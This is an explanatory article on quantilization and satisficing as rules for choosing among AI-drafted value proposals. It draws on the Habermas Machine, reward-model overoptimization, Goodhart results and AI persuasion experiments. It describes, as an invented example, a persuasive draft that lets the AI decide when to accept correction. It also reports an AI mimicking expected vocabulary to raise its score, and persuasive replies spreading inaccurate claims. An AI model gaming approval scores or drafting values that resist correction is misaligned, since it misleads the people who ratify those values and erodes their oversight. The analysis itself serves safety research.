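# Quantilization and satisficing as rules for choosing among AI-drafted value proposals

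## What is being chosen when an AI drafts values and people approve them?

A value proposal is a text in which an AI states values or principles that an AI system should follow, for people to approve or reject. Such texts matter because some developers train their models on them. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, its "constitution", and then learns from AI judgments based on the same list. Other methods train models on large numbers of human ratings and leave the underlying values unstated. According to *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of a written constitution is that people can read it and argue with it.

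AI systems already help to write the documents that set out how AI should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the text on which Anthropic trains its Claude models, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a reasoning model that proposed amendments to the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. An AI can write far more candidates than any group of people has time to read, so there has to be a rule for choosing among them. If the rule is to pick the draft people like best, it may select the most persuasive draft instead of the best one. Quantilization and satisficing are softer rules that bring chance into the choice to limit that harm.

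An AI system, the drafter, writes candidate value proposals. Each candidate gets a score that estimates how much people approve of it. The score comes either from asking people or from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate a text. A selection rule uses the scores to pick one draft, which people then ratify or send back.

Each part can fail while the other three work. If the drafter never writes a good proposal, there is nothing good to select. The score can favor length or charm. Even when the score is right about nearly every draft, the rule can pick out the one draft that is scored wrongly. And if the people who ratify the choice also supplied the score, a draft that persuaded them once will probably persuade them again.

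### An example with five drafts

Suppose that a drafter can produce only five proposals. The numbers are invented, and the scores run from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Chance that the drafter writes it | Approval score | True quality | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a bare list of familiar rules | 40% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B, the same rules with reasons | 30% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C, which also ranks the rules | 20% | 7 | 6 | 1 |
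| D, which also covers hard cases | 9% | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| E, a stirring text that quietly lets the AI decide when to accept correction | 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The column of chances is the base distribution, which gives the probability that the drafter produces each possible draft, before any selection. Language models generate text by sampling, so the same request yields different drafts on different tries, some often and some rarely. With real texts, nobody can write out the full column, so we can only sample drafts from it.

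The approval score is the number used to rank drafts. It estimates a draft's true quality, which is how good it would be to adopt the draft and which nobody can observe directly in practice. Hidden cost is the approval score minus the true quality. A dull but excellent draft could in principle have a negative hidden cost, but the usual convention treats hidden cost as zero or more because the concern is drafts that look better than they are. E is a persuasion-optimized outlier, a rare draft of low true quality that scores very high because it persuades its readers.

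The score in this example ranks A, B, C and D correctly, and those four make up 99% of what the drafter writes. Someone who checked the score on a few dozen typical drafts could easily conclude that it was reliable.

Three rules for using the score will recur.

- Best-of-n draws n drafts and adopts the one with the highest approval score, which is E whenever E is among them.
- A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by approval score; with q at 10%, that fraction holds only D and E, and the rule adopts D nine times in ten.
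- A satisficing rule picks at random from all drafts whose approval score clears a fixed threshold; with the threshold at 7, it adopts C, D or E in the proportions 20 to 9 to 1.

Here, "at random" means in proportion to the drafter's own probabilities. If every distinct text that clears the threshold had an equal chance, E would be chosen one time in three rather than one time in thirty. A quantilizer's guarantee about harm depends on weighting the texts by the drafter's probabilities.

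### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a well-tested system in which an AI drafts and people approve, though it drafts statements about public policy rather than values for an AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it to find wording that a divided group could endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A round on one question takes about fifteen minutes and goes as follows.

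1. Around five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model that the researchers had tuned for the task reads the opinions and produces candidate group statements. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give the number as 16.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings, and the system keeps only the winner.
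4. Four winners produced in this way go to the real participants, who rate and rank them. The Schulze method again picks one.
5. The participants write critiques of that statement. The machine drafts and selects again with the critiques in hand, the participants rank the revised statements, and each person finally says whether the revised winner is better than the first one.

The Schulze method counts how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate. It then links head-to-head wins into chains, where a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. It elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The designers wanted a rule that keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Chooi and colleagues object that the method lets a slight majority override a minority, and propose a rule based on vetoes instead.

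In the terms of the five-draft example, the tuned language model supplies the base distribution. The approval score comes from rankings, first predicted and then real, and the rule picks the top draft each time. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that they had tuned the model on statements that earlier participants rated as high in quality, so its base distribution leaned towards well-liked text before any vote. They also report that when they removed components one at a time, the simulated election, which is the selection step, turned out to contribute most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

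Published accounts differ on how many statements the machine selects from. Chooi and colleagues describe four separate simulated elections among 16 statements each, so the final four come from 64 texts. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the four as the leading statements of a single simulated election, and the 2026 paper by the machine's designers gives 32 candidates as an example. A text as rare as E, which the drafter writes once in a hundred tries, has about a 15% chance of appearing among 16 draws and about a 47% chance among 64.

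To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest margin over mediators who were amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected participants' rankings and ratings, but the machine's lead in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for it. A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority.

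Critique and revision raised approval further. In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time.

Deliberation with the machine also changed people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of its members on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after deliberation, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise comparably in 75 other groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so exposure to other views alone is unlikely to explain the change.

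The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. To test whether a slant in the machine's statements had influenced people's views, the researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side shifted further toward agreement. The estimated effect was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the check found no evidence of this influence but could not rule out a small effect.

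All of these figures measure approval and opinion, not true quality, which the experiments did not set out to measure. Tessler and colleagues point out that the machine does not check facts, and that ill-informed or harmful opinions can lead it to produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. A higher endorsement rate would not reveal this failure in the drafter's inputs.

### Grounded Constitutional AI

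*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes Grounded Constitutional AI, a system from Duke University that applies the same steps to principles for an AI. The system starts with people's written reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another and survey answers about which principles AI systems should follow. A language model rewrites each entry as one or more general principles. Software groups similar principles by meaning, and a language model condenses the most central members of each group into one candidate.

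To score a principle drawn from people's reasons, a language model applies it to pairs of answers and guesses which answer the person preferred. The score is roughly the share of relevant cases in which the guess is right, with a penalty for principles that seldom apply. For a principle drawn from the survey, the score measures how tightly the statements in its group cluster together, as a stand-in for consensus. The five top-scoring candidates from each source make up a constitution of ten principles, including "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner."

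Neither number measures anyone's approval of the principle itself. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that people never saw the principles the system scored, that the scores do not count as expressions of support, and that the system has no method of ratification. They present its output as a candidate for discussion.

The researchers showed 51 people the finished constitution alongside one that an earlier method had inferred from preferences without reasons. Forty-one preferred the new constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The older constitution was a weak comparison, since it dealt almost entirely with style and helpfulness ("Provide a detailed, well-explained answer"). Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time and showed no significant preference for either source. Factual accuracy was the reason people gave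 most often for choosing between the whole documents, but when people judged principles individually, factuality ranked only tenth out of twenty. People's approval of a document evidently isn't the sum of their approval of its principles, so a rule that picks the highest-scoring principles one by one may not produce the constitution people like most, or the best one.

OpenAI's 2025 process worked more like a filter. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. In the automated version of the process, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec where the two sets of rankings disagreed, and kept the changes that brought the rankings closer together. This resembles the first half of a satisficing rule, which keeps only drafts that meet a threshold, but OpenAI does not describe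 choosing at random among the changes that met it. OpenAI decided what to adopt through internal review and did not take the final wording back to the participants.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents do the scoring as well as the drafting. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may draft a group statement, and ranks the available statements. The winner under the Schulze method becomes the group's position. In one discussion, agents wrote 54 opinions without consulting their users on the topic, and 36 of these opened with the same phrase. If the agents' rankings are similarly uniform, the score partly reflects the habits of language models rather than the views of the people the agents represent.

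The Habermas Machine, Grounded Constitutional AI and Habermolt all take the top of a ranking, and OpenAI's automated loop keeps what passes a test. None of the four picks at random from the best drafts or those above a threshold.

### Ratification

A final human decision seems to guard against mistakes in the other three parts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) makes it a separate layer in which people can veto the result, partly because critics of AI mediation consider endorsement an inadequate measure of good deliberation. Revel and Pénigaud would go further by making AI-written group statements non-binding and having groups use them as a guide when thinking about what they want.

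How much protection a vote gives depends on how the voters go wrong. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which 1,000 citizens propose provisions for an AI constitution and a committee of 50 admits or rejects them. Developers, who are assumed to be honest, hold half the seats, and citizens drawn by lot hold the rest. An honest member correctly judges whether a provision is harmful 85% of the time. A run passes if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless. When bad-faith citizens tried to get harmful provisions adopted, at least 95% of runs passed as long as they made up no more than 55% of all citizens. At 60%, the median run still had 98% harmless provisions, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

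Much of that strength comes from the assumptions. When at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, under a mix of attacks, the constitution was typically wholly harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, and harmless if they held three quarters. The assumption that honest members are 85% accurate matters just as much. If they make mistakes independently, a majority of fifty honest members will almost never admit a harmful provision. But a persuasive draft can mislead many members at once. If it lowers each member's accuracy to 30%, the same committee will nearly always admit the harmful provision, and a larger committee is even more likely to.

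## Why not adopt the draft that people approve of most?

Adopting the draft with the highest approval score would be the best rule if scores were exact, but each score is the draft's true quality plus an error. This error corresponds to the hidden cost in the five-draft example, except that here it can also be negative. On a typical draft, the error may be small and as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Among the top-ranked drafts, most errors raise the score, because a draft can rank highly either by being good or by having its score inflated by error. The more drafts there are, the larger the biggest upward error is likely to be.

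### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win and overpay. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are right on average. Their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

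The table extends the example to 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts, using standard results for the largest of many normal draws. In the second column, all drafts are still assumed to be equally good. In the other columns, quality also varies, independently of the error and with the same spread. The figures are averages, in standard deviations above the average draft.

| Drafts compared | Top score if all drafts are equally good | Top score if quality varies | True quality of that draft | Its error |
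|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The share of the winning draft's lead that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. When quality varies as much as error, half of the lead is error, no matter how many drafts there are.

The top draft of 1,000 is badly overrated, but it is still better than the top draft of 100. Correcting for the overrating would halve every draft's lead and leave the ranking unchanged. The winner's curse alone is therefore a reason to expect less of the top draft, but not to choose a different one. The case for softer rules such as quantilization and satisficing depends on a worse kind of error.

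### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its middle. Wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average, whereas human height has thin tails, since nobody is five times as tall as the average adult. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a tail as heavy if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Formally, e^(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t above zero. Power laws, in which the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x^k, have heavy tails by this definition, but the normal distribution does not.

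Whether a very high score comes mostly from quality or from error depends on the tails of their distributions. Suppose that quality is normally distributed and a draft scores 6 standard deviations above average. If error is also normal, an even split (3 units of quality and 3 of error) is about 8,000 times more likely than average quality with 6 units of error, because two moderate deviations are more likely than one very large one. If error instead follows a power law whose density falls with the 3.5th power of its size, average quality with 6 units of error is about 8 times more likely than the even split. At a score of 10, average quality with 10 units of error is more than 20,000 times more likely than an even split.

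Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about the average quality of everything that scores above a threshold, as the threshold rises. Both assume that error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the definition above) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, average quality falls back to that of an unselected draft. With quality Q, error X and threshold t, E[Q | Q + X ≥ t] tends to E[Q]. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that selection gains nothing in the limit, not that the chosen draft is worse than average. The theorem also covers random choice above a threshold, so a satisficing rule with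 an extreme threshold has the same problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked how well score and quality correlate among the top-scoring fraction of candidates. If the error in the score is normally distributed, the correlation shrinks toward zero extremely slowly as that fraction gets smaller. If the error follows a power law and quality is confined between 0 and 1, the correlation turns negative, so higher-scoring candidates within the top group tend to have lower quality. In one of their examples, score and quality correlate at more than 0.99999 across all candidates. Yet as selection becomes stricter, average quality rises, then drops sharply and returns to the unselected average.

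If the error may be heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rough limit, choosing from a top fraction of drafts no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this limit allows discarding only about the bottom half, and at 0.99 it allows keeping only the top 14%.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows how fast these effects set in. With power-law error, the advantage of best-of-n over a random draft shrinks as n grows, and it shrinks faster the heavier the tail. If the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x², quadrupling a large number of drafts halves the remaining advantage. With normal error, quality keeps improving, but further gains require many more drafts. If quality has a ceiling that good drafts can approach gradually, halving the remaining distance to it requires raising the number of drafts to the fourth power, for example from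 100 to 100 million.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a somewhat more reassuring result. For a class of score distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones but no power laws, the winning score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n. This bound doesn't establish how good the winning draft is.

### When the error depends on quality

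An imperfect score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every draft scores two points too high, the ranking is still correct and selection still picks the best draft. Error does harm when it favors the drafts that selection would then pick. The same paper cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a changed prompt raised a score for an AI's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The AI had begun to mimic the expected vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects had not improved.

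Thin-tailed errors offer no protection if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the score is exact for very good and very bad drafts, but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. The noise is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre drafts, because noise can raise only their scores.

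*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for questions with right and wrong answers. Both kinds of answer get normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n helps at first and then hurts. The turn comes at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²],

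where μ is a group's average score and σ its standard deviation. Carried over to value proposals, suppose that sound drafts score one point higher on average than misleading ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the misleading drafts have a standard deviation of 1.3, the turn comes at about 260 drafts. If theirs is 1.5, it comes at about seven.

The winner's expected quality can also fall below the average for all candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest where quality is worst. As selection gets stricter, the winner's expected quality falls without limit, because extreme scores come mostly from the worst candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis of both 2024 papers to errors that depend on quality.

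The five-draft example has the same structure, since draft E has both the largest error and the lowest quality.

| Drafts drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring draft works best here with ten drafts. With a hundred, the winner is on average worse than a draft picked at random, although its score is much higher.

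### Measurements of quality under selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of this rise and fall. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to measure the quality of those answers.

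For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected answers and the base distribution. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. That makes d about 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β is the rate at which the gain per unit falls as d grows, so the total gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

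Reward models held up better under optimization when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. If that figure also applies to value proposals, a developer with a few hundred human judgments of them might have a score too weak to be worth optimizing.

Reinforcement learning, which trains the drafter itself toward high scores, produced the same rise and fall. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the quality attainable at a given distance from the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can then reach any average score, with divergence arbitrarily close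 to zero, by writing enormously high-scoring texts on rare occasions. KL divergence is an average over everything the model writes, so rare texts hardly affect it.

Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that quality fell in these experiments because selection pushed toward answers unlike any that the reward models had learned from. Independent normal error cannot explain the fall, since quality would then have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and a search for extreme inputs found nothing dramatic. They consider a link between error and quality the more likely explanation, though they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

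Later experiments confirmed the pattern and measured what limits the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest quality that selection could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each improvement takes many times more comparisons. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons. Their theory implies that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, because selecting from more candidates than that risks exploiting errors in the score.

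Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured quality by counting correct answers instead of using a gold model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The decline is therefore not an artifact of using one model to judge another. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality may instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, with at most one turning point in each case.

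### Persuasion as a source of error

Gao and colleagues say their set-up could not capture raters choosing answers that only appear to match what they want, or models actively manipulating the score. A persuasive value proposal can involve both problems.

A draft may win approval because it gives good reasons, and readers who approve of it for those reasons have judged correctly. The error is the approval a draft gains through a confident tone, flattery or more claims than anyone can check, all of which sway readers without informing them. Random noise in ratings cancels out over enough readers. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a result of this kind for reward models, showing that under mild assumptions, averaging many of them brings the outcome close to what an ideal score would give. But averaging cannot remove an error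 that the raters share, so enlarging a ratifying committee does not help when a draft misleads most of its members.

There are also reasons to expect this error to be heavy-tailed, or at least concentrated in a few drafts. If the effects of tone, framing and volume of argument multiply rather than add, a few drafts that combine all three will influence the judge far more than the rest. That influence can also feed back into the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, and selected among 100,000 versions of it using a measure that underestimated this tendency. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the highest-scoring version achieved less than 2% of the best attainable value. They caution that the model is simple and therefore only suggestive.

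More persuasive drafts may also tend to be worse. When length is limited, using more words to win approval leaves fewer for hard cases, and distracting readers raises approval more when a draft has a serious flaw. But good proposals are easier to defend honestly, so persuasive drafts could instead tend to be better. If that effect is stronger, choosing the most approved draft is much safer than the five-draft example suggests.

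*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to applying best-of-n to persuasion. 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after. In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later round), and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most.

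With openly available models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It raised a small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a much larger commercial model. When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not increase significantly.

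With the developers' own commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points on average, and nothing in one of the two rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. The danger of picking the top draft therefore depends on how much the drafts vary.

The reward model favored persuasive replies, though nobody had asked it to favor false ones. The persuasive replies tended to contain more factual claims, and a smaller share of those claims were accurate. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. For value proposals, this would mean that selection can raise the hidden cost even when the drafter doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

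The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 to 6.0 points more than the debaters, depending on the statistical model. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In another test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased donations by about 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

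Two of the 2026 findings are relevant to approval scores. First, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims left people feeling as well informed as true ones did. If raters can't detect false claims, they can't correct for them when they score a draft. Second, among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held right after reading would measure approval while persuasion was nearly at full strength, but the adopted values might stay in force long after readers had returned to their earlier views.

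Both studies measured political opinions, and the second also measured donations. Neither measured whether people would approve a statement of values for an AI. The persuaders had instructions to persuade, which a drafter of value proposals normally would not. Most of the evidence also comes from live conversation, whereas a proposal is a fixed text. The 2025 study also tested fixed messages of 200 words. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that they still moved opinion by about 7 points.

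Neither study measured how persuasive power is distributed across texts, so a heavy tail is an inference. The human persuaders in the 2026 study differed little from one another, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so there is no sign that a few were exceptionally persuasive. An approval scale that stops at 10 also cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The important question is then which drafts score highest, and in the five-draft example E does.

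## What does a quantilizer guarantee about harm?

Under best-of-n, each extra draft raises the chance that a rare, overrated text will appear and be chosen. A quantilizer puts a fixed limit on how likely any text is to be chosen, however well it scores. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 for AI systems that choose actions, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The base distribution might consist of the actions a person would plausibly take, and the score is the expected usefulness of each action. Her theorems don't depend on what the options are, so they also apply to value proposals ranked by approval.

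MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. Satisficing here has the loose sense of aiming for a good result rather than the best possible one, with no fixed approval threshold.

### The definition

Write B(d) for the probability that the drafter produces draft d, and s(d) for the draft's approval score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a definition along the following lines. Let t be the lowest score that at most a fraction q of the base distribution exceeds. A q-quantilizer then adopts draft d with probability

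- B(d)/q, if s(d) is above t;
- zero, if s(d) is below t;
- a share of whatever probability is left over, if s(d) equals t.

In the last case, the cut-off falls within a group of tied drafts, which here share the remainder in proportion to B(d). In the five-draft example with q at 20%, E and D together fill half of the top fifth. C fills the other half, though the drafter writes C twice as often as needed to fill it. The rule adopts E 5% of the time, D 45% and C 50%.

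At q = 1, the rule adopts a draft sampled at random from the base distribution, regardless of score. As q shrinks toward zero, the rule comes to adopt only the highest-scoring draft that the drafter can produce. In the five-draft example, it always adopts E once q falls to 1%.

### From a ceiling on probability to a ceiling on harm

The guarantee takes two steps. First, no draft becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. A draft above the cut-off becomes exactly 1/q times likelier, and a draft below it becomes impossible. Drafts at the cut-off cannot exceed the limit either, because the drafts scoring t or more make up at least a fraction q of the base distribution, which leaves enough room for the remaining probability. If P(d) is the probability that the rule adopts d, then for every draft

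P(d) ≤ B(d)/q.

Second, let c(d) be any cost of adopting draft d, provided that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(d) and adding up over all drafts gives

Σ P(d)c(d) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(d)c(d).

The left side is the expected harm from using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from adopting a random draft. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as a random draft, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. MIRI gives the same figures. The bound requires harm to be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

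The inequality holds for every non-negative cost, so nobody has to specify the cost in advance, and it covers kinds of harm that the people who built the score never thought of. If the cost is one when something bad happens and zero otherwise, the inequality limits the probability of the bad event. For example, if a fraction ε of the drafter's texts would mislead their readers, a q-quantilizer adopts a misleading one with probability at most ε/q. This form is the useful one in practice, because a language model seldom writes the same long text twice, so the relevant probability is that of writing a certain kind of text.

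When c is the hidden cost, the inequality also gives a floor for true quality, meaning the score minus the hidden cost. The quantilizer's expected true quality is at least its expected score minus k/q, where k is the average hidden cost of a random draft. In the five-draft example, k is 0.67. At q = 0.1 the expected score is 8.2, so the floor is 8.2 − 6.7 = 1.5, while the actual expected quality is 6.5. The floor is so low because it must hold even if all the hidden cost is in the top tenth of drafts. In the example, three quarters of it is in B and C, which the rule never adopts. A developer who knew only k and the scores could not rule out that the top tenth held all the hidden cost, and would get a higher floor, 4.95, by adopting a random draft.

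### Why no other rule does better

A quantilizer ignores all differences in score within the top fraction. Taylor proved that no rule that takes more account of those differences offers the same protection with better drafts.

The first half shows that the ceiling on probability is unavoidable. Suppose a rule guarantees at most 1/q times the expected harm of a random draft, however much harm each draft would do, yet makes one draft more than 1/q times as likely to be adopted as it would be at random. Let that draft do 1 unit of harm and every other draft none. Expected harm is then just the probability of adopting that draft, so the rule's expected harm is more than 1/q times that of a random draft, and the guarantee fails. Any rule with this guarantee must therefore keep the probability of every draft within the ceiling.

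The second half shows that among all rules with this ceiling, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. Let w(d) be the quantilizer's probability ratio, P(d)/B(d), and let v(d) be the ratio under a rival rule. Both lie between 0 and 1/q, and both average to 1 over the base distribution, because each rule's probabilities add up to 1. Now consider the sum

Σ B(d) · [w(d) − v(d)] · [s(d) − t].

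If a draft scores above t, w is at the ceiling, so neither bracket is negative. If it scores below t, w is zero, so neither bracket is positive. If it scores exactly t, the second bracket is zero. No term is negative in any of these cases, so the sum is at least zero. Since w and v have the same average, the terms containing t cancel and leave the quantilizer's expected score minus the rival's, so the rival's expected score cannot be higher.

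One way to picture this argument is to pour one unit of probability into containers, one for each draft d, with each holding at most B(d)/q. A quantilizer fills them from the highest-scoring draft down, which gives the highest possible average score.

Carey proves that a rule has no guarantee if it can adopt something outside the base distribution, because all the harm might come from such options. The Habermas Machine revises its winning statement in response to critiques, and a committee might likewise edit a value proposal after a quantilizer had picked it. The edited text could be one that the drafter would almost never have written, and then the quantilizer's limit on expected harm would not cover it.

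The other consequence is that the rule must involve some randomness. A rule that always chooses the same text d has a probability ratio of 1/B(d), which is enormous for all but very short texts. Carey raises this problem for methods that add a bonus for ordinary-looking options to the score and then choose the option with the highest total. The bonus can change which option is chosen, but that option still gets all the probability.

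Others have reached the same rule from different questions. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) wanted a version of best-of-n whose results would not get worse as n grew. They maximised the expected score minus a penalty on any probability beyond M times the base distribution's, and found that the solution is to draw at random from the top 1/M of the base distribution. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they do not cite Taylor's paper. Carey mentions an earlier rediscovery by Mishra and colleagues (2017), in work on planning with a learned model of the world. Maximising the score under a cap on the probability ratio leads to this rule, but whether the ratio is the right thing to cap depends on what kind of error the score contains.

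### A one-in-a-thousand outlier

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is a persuasion-optimized outlier, and these outliers score higher than all other drafts. With q at 0.1, the rule draws from the top 100 of every 1,000 drafts. One of those 100 is an outlier, so the chance of adopting one is 1%. The chance rises to 10% with q at 0.01, when the pool shrinks to the top 10, and to 100% with q at 0.001, when only the outlier is left.

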